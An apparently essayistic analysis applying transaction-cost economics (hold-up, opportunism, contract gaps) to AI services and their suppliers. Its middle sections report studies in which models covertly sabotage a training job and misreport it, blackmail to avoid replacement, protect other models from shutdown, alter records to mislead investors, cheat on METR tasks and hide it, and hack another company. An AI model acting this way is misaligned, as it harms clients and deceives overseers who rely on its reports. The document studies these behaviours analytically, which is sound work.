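Economists have argued for decades about General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, a Detroit company that made car bodies. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 per cent of the company and signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed (fixed-roof) bodies from Fisher Body. The price was cost plus 17.6 per cent, with limits tied to what other carmakers paid. In 1926 General Motors bought the remaining shares.

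Benjamin Klein made the merger of General Motors and Fisher Body famous as a case of hold-up in his 1978 article with Crawford and Alchian, and developed the account in 1988. Making bodies for a particular car took specific investments, and the exclusive contract protected Fisher Body against losing its main customer. Then demand for closed cars grew much faster than the companies had expected, and General Motors came to depend heavily on Fisher Body.

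The price formula now worked against General Motors. It counted labour and transport as costs but not interest on capital. A body that cost 100 to make and deliver earned Fisher Body a margin of 17.60. If new machinery cut the cost to 80, the margin fell to 14.08, and Fisher Body still had to pay for the machinery out of that margin. According to Klein, Fisher Body used too much labour and refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, until General Motors found the arrangement intolerable and bought the company.

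In 2000, Coase, in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, and Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber, in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, went back to the historical records and rejected this story. Fisher Body had put most of the plants it built in the early 1920s close to General Motors' assembly plants, and they found no good evidence that it had chosen wasteful methods. Some of the Fisher brothers, who ran the company, already held senior positions at General Motors before 1926. General Motors also owned 60 per cent of Fisher Body, so it had a claim on 60 cents of every extra dollar of profit that Fisher Body made by overcharging it.

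Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber concluded that the two companies had trusted each other. In their view, General Motors bought the rest of Fisher Body to coordinate production and inventories better, secure enough bodies, and have the Fisher brothers as executives. Klein has since defended a narrower version of his account, centred on Fisher Body's reluctance to build a plant at Flint, Michigan, where General Motors assembled Buicks.

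The records are therefore strong evidence against the claim that Fisher Body generally kept its plants away from General Motors, though Flint remains open to dispute. They don't rule out that General Motors feared a hold-up, since a company may buy its supplier to prevent one that hasn't happened yet. But Coase had also pointed to A. O. Smith, which made car frames for General Motors with specialised equipment. General Motors faced a similar hazard there, yet A. O. Smith remained independent for decades.

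The coordination account gives some support to the view that honest firms may merge, though less than it first seems to. General Motors already owned most of Fisher Body, so the purchase doesn't show what two separate companies would do. But it does suggest a difficulty that can arise without guile. Before 1926 Fisher Body had other shareholders, so if General Motors wanted it to move a plant or hold larger stocks, and this cost Fisher Body money, an honest manager would have had to ask who should pay. That question mattered much less once General Motors was the only owner.

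Two firms that kept a general clause could have agreed in advance how to divide such costs. The 1919 contract was an attempt at something like this, using a price formula, and General Motors gave it up about three years early. Klein thinks Fisher Body had exploited it. His critics think General Motors simply wanted closer coordination than the contract provided, and the records they have published don't fully settle the question.

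## Self-interest and deceit in AI services

Williamson's honest foundry keeps its promises but still wants money. The claim that an AI service has no self-interest could mean that it has no lasting goals of its own, so it pursues nothing once the task ends. It could also mean that the service shares its client's objective, or only that the service does not deceive.

An agent can have long-term plans, pursue the wrong objective, or deceive people without doing the other two. A human consultant may have plans for the next ten years and never mislead a client. A service that designs valves may pursue nothing after it delivers the drawing, yet aim at the wrong thing while drawing because its developers trained it to pass a pressure simulation. A service that fully shares its client's objective may lie to other people on the client's behalf.

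| Claim about the service | Does the general clause need it? | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| It has no lasting goals | No | The service bargains for itself or acts to stay in operation |
| It shares its client's objective | Only within the job | The service fills gaps in ways that defeat the purpose of the work |
| It does not deceive | Yes, and it must also volunteer relevant facts | The other side can't find the best adjustment |

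In Williamson's account, a foundry with lasting goals can still honor the general clause, a promise to do whatever brings the most joint profit. If an AI service takes no share of the gains, the joint profit is the client's profit, leaving aside what the company that owns the service wants.

Having no lasting goals would still help against hold-up. A service with no use for money would have no reason of its own to ask for the extra 55 that the foundry could have charged for the reinforced valves.

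### Drexler's case against lasting goals

Drexler starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any final goal will usually achieve more of it by staying in existence, keeping its goals and acquiring resources, so it might resist being switched off. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals that concern the future. An AI translator would waste any effort it spent on staying in operation, however capable it became, so developers who train it to be quick and cheap to run will tend to remove such effort.

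He extends this to larger jobs by dividing them into tasks that someone has to finish within a budget, such as consulting users, choosing systems, supplying resources, checking quality and upgrading the software. This works less well for jobs with no natural end. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions Project Vend, in which an AI agent runs a shop in an office. Staying in business is part of a shopkeeper's job, so the agent needs at least one of the subgoals that a translator can do without.

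Drexler also argues that AI systems don't seek the rewards that developers use to train them. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They call the score a reward, which suggests that the system wants it, but the training software only uses it to adjust the system. When DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games, researchers had to rescale the scores from different games to get a useful training signal, rather than add them up as if they measured how well off the agent was. Training also pools the experience of many copies, so no copy learns only from its own rewards.

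This is a good reason not to assume that a trained system pursues its score, but it leaves open what the system does pursue. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare a reward to an incomplete contract, because a designer can't write down everything that matters. They conclude that AI agents optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Drexler accepts that systems trained by reward can be dangerous. His example is a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in prices and then crash a power grid.

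He was more confident that services wouldn't collude against their client. He argued that even if several very capable systems each had a reason to mislead the people questioning them, they would find it hard to do so together. Collusion is easier when there are few systems, when they are similar, and when they interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. A designer can make it harder by using many different systems, appointing critics that can each expose a false answer, and running fixed copies that keep no memory from one question to the next.

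Pricing software shows how much depends on those conditions. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent algorithms, repeatedly setting prices against one another, learned to keep them above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began using such software in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms try too few alternatives to discover that undercutting is profitable, which would let them collude without deceiving anyone. This is consistent with Drexler's argument, since sellers who watch each other's prices meet his conditions for collusion. But his safeguards have to be designed, and nobody designed the petrol market to prevent collusion.

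Drexler also admitted that AI services working together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He saw no clear line between agents and non-agents and called for more research on how to avoid such behaviour. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went outside their task and together hacked another company, Hugging Face, over several days. METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

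### Language models as self-interested agents

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make nearly the opposite assumption in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They consider a supervising agent that divides a job among other agents and combines their results. They argue that this arrangement fits economists' models of a principal who delegates to an agent with private information and different goals.

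There is a strong case that AI agents hold private information. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and each agent fills its window with different material. The supervisor doesn't see what the other agents have read and can't interpret their internal calculations. It could ask for everything, but then it would be redoing the work it had delegated.

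Rauba and colleagues grant that private information does no harm if the agents share the supervisor's aims and report truthfully. Their position therefore depends on goals diverging, and their evidence for that comes from other people's experiments. They treat scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the client doesn't share, as a case of problems that economists already know. It is moral hazard when an agent accepts a task and quietly does something else, and adverse selection when an agent behaves well in testing so that people will release it, then acts on other goals.

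The economic models come with remedies, but some of these assume that the agent wants something. In one example, a miner finds gold worth either 2,000 or 500. His chance of the better find is two-thirds if he works hard and one-third if he doesn't. His employer, like the travelling salesman's, can't see how hard he works. On a fixed wage the miner doesn't work hard, and the employer expects to make 1,000. If the employer adds a bonus of 100 for the better find, the miner works hard and the expected profit rises to about 1,433.

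A bonus persuades the miner because he can spend it. In reply to a similar doubt, Rauba and colleagues argue that developers train language models to optimise an objective, so a model of rational self-interest may suit them better than it suits people. This overlooks Drexler's distinction between the training process and the system it produces. Hadfield and Koh report that language models choose as if they had consistent preferences in some experiments, while other work disputes that those preferences are stable. They consider the evidence insufficient. If a model's preferences change with the wording of a prompt, the client cannot rely on a bonus to influence it. Rauba and colleagues' other remedy, limiting what an agent can do, works whatever the agent's preferences are.

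### Experiments on covert behaviour

Much of the evidence for diverging goals comes from simulated workplaces. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in situations where someone planned to replace them, or where their goals conflicted with their employer's. Rauba and colleagues quote the study's finding that models from every developer sometimes turned to blackmail or leaked secrets to competitors when nothing else would prevent replacement or achieve their goals. Rauba and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues as evidence that models have developed goals nobody gave them.

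Lynch and colleagues' newer study, from summer 2026, reports rates of several kinds of misbehaviour. An auditing language model simulates the tested model's coworkers and workplace. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another language model, GPT-5.5, classified the results.

In one scenario, an AI laboratory tells its research agent to run a training job that the agent has already objected to. The job would remove a model's capacity for introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run it planted a file of zeros that the training program loaded in place of the real settings, so the job appeared to succeed but changed nothing. It then reported that the run had finished without errors. This was a half-truth, a form of guile in Williamson's sense, because it omitted the substitution. Gemini admitted the change only after the project's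 leader asked whether the summary had left anything out.

Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and it did so once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the job without permission in 11 of 20 runs, but told the team each time. Such a service meets the general clause's requirement to disclose but not its requirement to cooperate.

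The same study tested models as judges of other models' work. The judges read 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to say whether it had followed the instruction. The right answer was always "no", but some judges were told that the developer would use each "no" to train such refusals away. Under that condition, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 85.6 per cent of 90 attempts. Its error rate fell to 16.7 per cent when the researchers said instead that they would train against the transcripts labelled "yes". For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. Judges from other developers had error rates of 1.1 to 14.4 per cent under the first condition, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

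The research agent was protecting another model and the judges were defending refusals they approved of, so neither case looks like a foundry seeking a higher price. Opportunism is a kind of self-interest, so strictly speaking these cases fall outside it. But the client is no better off, because it still receives a false report from a service with a reason to give one.

Models may also protect each other. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven leading models, and all seven tried at significant rates to keep other models from being shut down. The research suggests that a supervising agent may inflate another agent's performance review if a bad one could lead to that agent's shutdown.

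Some deceit also serves the client. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the founder of a failing company has paid himself $35,000 and wants an agent to tidy the records before investors see them. In all 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 altered records that could have served as evidence. GPT-5.5 did so in 13 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the agents altered the records, the founder got what he asked for and the investors were misled. If the pump firm and the foundry each sent a service to negotiate, obedient services would be no more honest than the firms that sent them. The general clause therefore requires a service to be truthful to the other side as well as to its client.

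### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model that appears to be scheming may be acting on an ambiguous instruction, playing a part suggested by the prompt, or following a trained habit of finishing the task. It may also have a real goal of its own, and we often can't tell which from the behaviour alone. In one study they cite, models sabotaged their own shutdown even when instructed to allow it. Other researchers later traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

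Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence that a behaviour occurs from evidence that it does harm and evidence of why it happens. To learn why it happens, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes too. The sabotage runs show mainly that the behaviour occurs. The experiment with the judges also tests a cause, because the researchers kept the transcripts fixed and changed only what the judges believed would happen to the labels. It is good evidence that the expected consequence affected the answer, but not that the judges had a lasting goal, since each made a single decision.

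The rates are also less exact than they look. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers from another kind of misalignment test in several reasonable ways, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Lynch and colleagues say that their error bars don't account for mistakes by the judge, and that they searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave. Their figure of 11 covert interventions in 20 runs therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance that a service will deceive a client in ordinary work.

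The forum post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial scenarios as a way to map which circumstances lead to which behaviour. That is a fair defence, but a buyer also needs to know how often those circumstances arise. Evidence from more realistic settings is harder to interpret. In *Agents of Chaos*, a study carried out in February 2026, several agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer system showed they had not. They may have been lying or simply mistaken.

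The distinction matters to a client because clearer instructions can prevent a misunderstanding but won't do much about deceit. The experiment with the judges suggests that both were present. When the researchers defined "followed the instruction" strictly, Claude Mythos Preview's errors fell from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, though in most of its other attempts it returned no valid label, usually because it refused to give one. In a separate test the researchers kept the loose definition but let the judges decline openly. The judges still gave wrong answers, at rates from 4.4 per cent for Mythos Preview to 26.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

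### Gaming a score

A service can break the spirit of an agreement without a motive like the foundry's. Suppose a developer trains a valve-design service by running each drawing through a simulator and rewarding the ones that pass. If the simulator wrongly passes some bad designs, training will strengthen whatever habits produce them. The finished service then delivers drawings that pass the simulator but produce valves that burst. A foundry that keeps to the letter of a contract and ignores its purpose gives its client the same result, but it does so to save money, while the service gains nothing it can keep.

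METR (2026) encountered cheating when it tried to measure how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was. METR gives a model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It counts a model as cheating if the model tries to score better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

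| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, and they differ only in how METR treated the cheating. A client who judged the model by its results without noticing the cheating would greatly overrate it.

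Exploiting a bug resembles keeping to the letter of a contract, but using a disallowed method is an ordinary breach. METR also found that the model concealed some of its misbehaviour, and incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A flawed score can explain why a system takes shortcuts. Concealment is closer to guile, although training could also produce it if graders rewarded work whose faults they couldn't see.

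METR was partly reassured that the cheating was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says that this changed none of its conclusions.

### Testing identical copies

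Williamson's theory requires only that a few people cheat and that nobody can tell which ones. The experiments show that some AI models deceive in some circumstances, so a cautious buyer can't assume that a service never will. But Williamson was describing people. Each foundry has a different owner with different temptations, so the pump firm learns little about one foundry by dealing with another.

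AI services may run as identical copies of one model, which, as Drexler notes, a developer can test before release. The pump firm can test it too. In the earlier example, the safeguard cost 3 per contract and prevented a loss of 100 if a foundry exploited a gap. If the firm instead uses one model that exploits a gap in a fraction *p* of its jobs, the safeguard is worth buying only if 100*p* is more than 3, or *p* is above 3 per cent.

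The firm can test whether a model cheats. A model that cheats in 3 per cent of jobs has a probability of 0.97ⁿ of completing *n* independent tests without cheating, which falls below 5 per cent at 99 tests. If the firm runs about a hundred tests and finds no cheating, it has good grounds for dropping the safeguard on every later job. It could not test a foundry this way, because the foundry would refuse a hundred trial contracts and would realise after a few that it was being tested.

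A model may recognise that it is being tested. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Covert sabotage was about as common in those runs as in the others, but recognising a test can affect behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of blackmail in the original 2025 scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent. A calculation based on tests therefore works only if the model treats tests and jobs alike. The result also applies only to the version and instructions that the firm tested. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the firm may need to test again if the model is updated or the order is rewritten.

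Identical copies can also fail together. If the pump firm places twenty contracts with twenty foundries and each has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, it should expect to lose 100 on about one of them. If it instead gives all twenty jobs to copies of one model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that every job triggers, the expected loss is still 100. But the firm will probably lose nothing, and has one chance in twenty of losing 2,000.

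## The interests of the companies that own AI services

A company that owns an AI service wants to make money, even if the service never lies and wants nothing for itself. The company decides what the service costs, who may use it and when it stops, so it can act opportunistically even if the pump firm has tested the service and found it honest. The client can also act opportunistically through the service, because a service that faithfully represents the foundry in a negotiation will press the foundry's advantage.

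### What a supplier can do to its buyers

Suppose the pump firm rents a language model to check drawings against the safety code. It trains the model further on its own past drawings (fine-tuning), writes instructions that suit the model, and tests it for cheating. Most of this work is worth little with any other model, so it is a specific investment, like the foundry's mould.

Suppliers regularly withdraw models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 would stop answering requests on 11 December 2026. Fine-tuned versions stop on the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), so customers lose their investment in fine-tuning, however well it worked.

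The replacement may also cost more. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs $1.00 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $5.00 per million of output, compared with $0.25 and $2.00 for GPT-5 mini. If the pump firm uses 1,000 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month, its bill rises from $450 to $1,500. The smaller GPT-6 Luna would cut the bill to $150, but if Luna can't do the job, the firm will pay the extra $1,050 a month for as long as leaving OpenAI would cost it more.

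TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google announced it would send requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models from 1 December 2026, instead of ending the service. The customer's software keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost change. A pump firm that missed the announcement would go on relying on tests of a model it no longer used.

OpenAI and Google announced these changes in advance, so they deceived nobody, and the newer models may well be better. The pump firm still has to pay to adapt and test again.

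A supplier can also enter its buyer's market. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, consider companies that sell specialised services through an orchestrator, a general agent that takes a user's request and chooses which services to call. The orchestrator's owner controls the ranking and can replace an outside service with its own. If a company has tailored its service to one orchestrator, it can't recover that investment elsewhere, and the owner can capture part of the value. Hydari and Muzaffar expect a company to be safer if clients need it to be accountable for the result. An engineering company that signs off valve calculations and keeps the evidence is harder to replace than one that only does the calculations. Their argument is theoretical, but the coding tool Cursor faced several of these hazards in 2026.

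### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor helps programmers write and review code. It became popular partly because users could choose among models from several companies, as The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) explains. Some of those companies also sold their own coding agents, and Fortune lists OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code among Cursor's competitors.

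SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. According to Infobae's *OpenAI termina su alianza con Cursor porque ahora pertenece a SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX obtained the right in April either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for a partnership. It completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in shares.

On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Access Revoked*, the admission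 concerned using OpenAI's models to generate training data. OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed, but it refused to supply future models, including Astra, its most advanced.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor. Users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) pointed out that this wouldn't work for autocomplete, background agents and several other features. Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) noted that Cursor already offered an alternative of its own, Grok 4.5, built with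 SpaceX's AI division.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November instead of cutting it off, and set no new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026). SpaceX then renamed the tool Grok Build, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI had therefore reversed both the cutoff and its refusal to supply new models.

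The agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI hasn't said what these protections are, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams. Clubic repeats other guesses from the news site TechCrunch, for example that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, but these are unconfirmed.

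### Hold-up or refusal to supply a rival

A supplier that holds up a buyer wants to keep selling to it, and uses the buyer's specific investment as leverage to get better terms. But when the buyer is a rival, the supplier may refuse to sell at all, because it may gain more from the rival's weakness than from any price the rival would pay.

The Cursor case resembles a hold-up. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years when it threatened to withdraw its models, and the two sides then agreed on new terms. But OpenAI made no public demand for more money, and it used a cancellation right Cursor had already accepted. If Truell's figure is right, Cursor also had little to lose. Truell had a reason to play down the damage, though, and even a small share of traffic could include customers who would have left without OpenAI's models.

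There are also signs of rivalry. In *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the market-research firm IDC argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive tool. OpenAI's own Codex stood to gain. But OpenAI gave Cursor access to Astra three months later, so it is unlikely that it was determined to cut off a rival's access to its models.

OpenAI gave a different reason, which was fear of opportunism by the buyer. A customer can promise not to train a competing model on OpenAI's outputs and then do it anyway, and the breach is hard to detect. If that was the real worry, the December agreement looks like what Williamson calls a hybrid, in which two companies keep trading under stronger safeguards. This reading fits the known facts best, but the financial terms are undisclosed, and the case for hold-up would be stronger if SpaceX paid much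 more to keep the same access.

Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, another coding tool, looks more like an ordinary refusal. AI Central reports that Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, after discovering that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. The newsletter describes both decisions as enforcing a ban on using Claude to build competing AI systems. The ban explains the OpenAI decision better than the Windsurf one, because the only trigger the newsletter gives for restricting Windsurf is the possible purchase. It mentions no demand for better terms, so its account gives no evidence of hold-up.

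OpenAI acted after a sale, under a clause written for that event, and gave 76 days' notice. Anthropic acted on the prospect of a sale. There is no good evidence of guile in either case, so neither is clearly opportunism in Williamson's sense. But a buyer's investment loses its value whether the supplier is greedy, suspicious or competitive, and the buyer needs different protection in each case. A fixed price helps against a supplier that wants more money but not against one that won't sell, so the buyer also needs a promise of continued supply or an alternative supplier.

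### Owning the weights or using several suppliers

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A firm that has a copy of the weights and the right to use them can vertically integrate by running the model on its own machines, where no supplier can withdraw or alter it. A firm can also use several suppliers, which keeps its investment from becoming specific to one of them.

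Whether it is cheaper for the pump firm to keep a second supplier's model ready or to run its own depends on how much it has invested in adaptation. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that its supplier withdraws the model and the firm has to repeat all its adaptation. Keeping a second supplier's model ready costs 12 a year and reduces the loss from a withdrawal by 70 per cent. Running its own model costs 25 a year more than renting and removes the risk.

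| Cost of adapting to a model | Expected yearly cost with one supplier | With a second supplier ready | With its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 25 |
| 300 | 60 | 30 | 25 |

Williamson would predict this pattern. The firm relies on the market when little is at stake, pays for a safeguard when more is, and owns the asset when it has a great deal to lose. But a model it owns will fall behind newer ones, and the firm still has to buy or rent computers. Having several suppliers protects a buyer less if all of them want to take its market, which was a real possibility for Cursor.

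Cursor used both responses. It offered models from several companies, and after its sale to SpaceX it said that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Cursor went on using many models under its new owner, and SpaceX says it will keep supporting other companies' models.

The pump firm could likewise own the weights of its calculating service, rent the drawing service from either of two suppliers, and keep them as separate agents. If it rented one general agent for all three design jobs, a single supplier could stop all three at once.

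### Agents that bargain for rival clients

The pump firm and the foundry might also each send an AI agent to negotiate the price of valves. Both agents could be truthful and obedient, but their clients would still want opposite things.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Coasean Singularity?* (Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) for the idea that AI agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs and make efficient agreements tailored to each deal. This is speculative but plausible for many of the costs that Coase listed, such as finding a partner, comparing prices and drafting terms. It is less plausible for hold-up, because lower bargaining costs don't help someone who, like the foundry, has to invest first and can't rely on the other side's promise.

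Wyse and colleagues tested whether agents could solve this problem with contracts. Two copies of a language model played a game on a four-by-four board, each told to maximise its own score. A player gives up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points and each leftover chip adds 5, but a player who never arrives scores nothing.

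On some boards Red can finish alone and Blue can't. Red then scores 70 and Blue 0. If Red pays for one of Blue's moves, Red drops to 65 and Blue rises to 75. Blue could promise to give Red 20 of those points. They would then have 85 and 55, and both would be better off than if Red had finished alone. But Red has to pay before Blue reaches the goal, so Red has to trust the promise.

In the main version of the game, players promised to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to. On average, they failed to pay 32 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Some players had run out of the right chips, so not every failure was a broken promise.

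The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. They tried three kinds of contract, and also ran a version in which players swapped chips immediately. The table gives the players' combined score as a percentage of the best possible score, averaged over six models and 80 boards.

| Contract | Players promise later help | Players swap chips immediately |
|---|---|---|
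| None | 77 | 81 |
| A list of squares each will pay for, which a program enforces | 89 | 84 |
| A share of the final points, which a program enforces | 78 | 82 |
| A plain-language agreement, which another model interprets | 75 | 73 |

The list of squares added 12 percentage points when help came later and only 3 when the players could swap at once. Hold-up theory would predict this difference, since a binding contract is worth more to a player who has to rely on a promise.

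Plain-language agreements took little effort to reach but sometimes left the agents worse off. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with such an agreement, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with the list. The agreements covered about as many squares as the lists did, but not quite enough to finish. Players with these agreements then arranged less of the extra help they needed, often reasoning that the contract already provided it.

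The agents were also poor at finding deals that benefited both sides. On boards where only Red could finish alone, without a contract no model left both players better off than they would have been alone. With the points contract, this happened on 10 per cent of those boards. The list of squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly raise the stronger player's.

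In a separate comparison using GPT-4.1, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when both players could see each other's position and 5.1 when neither could, so openness helped the side with more power. Williamson's general clause avoids this by fixing how the parties divide the gains before they disclose anything. Without that agreed division, a promise to disclose is risky for the weaker party.

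The six models were already old by 2026, and five of them played each board only once. The researchers instructed the players to be selfish, so the results show how agents behave when they serve clients with interests of their own, not whether the models have such interests. The game also leaves out the unforeseen events that matter most to Williamson, because a program can list every square in advance. Wyse and colleagues accept that exact contracts may do worse when nobody can foresee every outcome.

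The pump firm and the foundry could agree to instruct both agents to seek the highest joint profit. But the foundry could secretly give its agent other instructions, and an obedient agent would follow them. If the pump firm bought the foundry, it would control both agents' instructions. It could keep the agents separate, one specialized in pumps and the other in furnaces, and they would no longer serve rival clients.

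## The cost of specifying a task

Even if the pump firm controlled every agent that works on its valve, and none of them lied or wanted anything for itself, the firm would still have to tell them what to make. Specification cost is the cost of stating what the client wants, plus the loss from whatever the client leaves unsaid or the other side misreads. Reducing one part usually increases the other.

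Bounded rationality is enough to produce this cost, since honest people also leave gaps and misread each other, as in Hodgson's story of the assistant. In Tirole's model in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2008), imagining contingencies and working out what a term would imply take effort, so the parties rely on rules of thumb and leave the contract incomplete.

### When a clause is worth writing

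The pump firm is deciding whether its order should say which alloy to use if a new safety rule forbids the usual one. Drafting the clause costs 2. There is a 5 per cent chance of such a rule, and using the wrong alloy would then cost the firm 100. The firm should write the clause if the chance of the rule times the loss is greater than the drafting cost.

The expected loss depends on who fills the order. A foundry that exploits gaps will use whichever alloy suits it, so the expected loss is 5% × 100 = 5, and the firm should spend the 2 to write the clause. An honest supplier tries to do what the firm would want. If it guesses correctly four times in five, the expected loss is 5% × 20% × 100 = 1, and the firm should leave the clause out.

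If the drafting cost is *c*, the chance of the contingency *p*, the loss *L* and the supplier's chance of guessing correctly *g*, the clause is worth writing when

*p*(1 − *g*)*L* > *c*.

With the numbers above, that means whenever *g* is below 60 per cent.

Honesty therefore shortens the contract and halves the firm's average cost per gap, from 2 to 1. An order with forty such gaps would still cost the firm 40 on average, even though nobody cheated.

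An honest supplier can also ask the firm what to do if the rule changes. If the chance of a change is 5% and answering the question costs the firm 10 in lost time, the expected cost is 5% × 10 = 0.5.

| How the firm deals with the contingency | Expected cost per order |
|---|---|
| Writes the clause | 2 |
| Leaves a gap that the foundry exploits | 5 |
| Leaves a gap that an honest supplier fills by guessing | 1 |
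| Leaves a gap that an honest supplier asks about | 0.5 |

Asking costs least here because the firm answers only when the rule has changed. This depends on the supplier noticing when something is missing and not asking otherwise. If it also asks one needless question in every twenty orders, the cost rises to 1, which is no better than guessing.

The firm can do this calculation only for contingencies it has thought of. For the others, it can explain what the valve is for. Suppose a sentence saying that the valve will carry drinking water costs 2 to write and raises the supplier's chance of guessing correctly from 80 to 90 per cent on ten gaps. The sentence saves 0.5 on each gap, or 5 altogether, even if the firm doesn't know what the gaps are.

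### Economists on contract detail

Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, trace two kinds of gap in a contract to the cost of describing the parties' behaviour and circumstances. A contract leaves discretion when it doesn't specify a party's obligations in enough detail, as when the pump firm lets the foundry choose the alloy. It is rigid when the obligations don't change enough with circumstances, as when the order requires bronze whatever the safety rules turn out to be. An honest supplier makes discretion much safer, but it may still follow a rigid term to the client's detriment.

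Shavell (2006), in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, shows that parties may leave gaps in a contract even if they have the same information and never renegotiate. Each term costs something to write, and the parties can keep the contract simple because they expect a court to interpret it. An AI service that guesses well what its client left unsaid does a similar job before the work starts, whereas a court usually interprets a contract after something has gone wrong.

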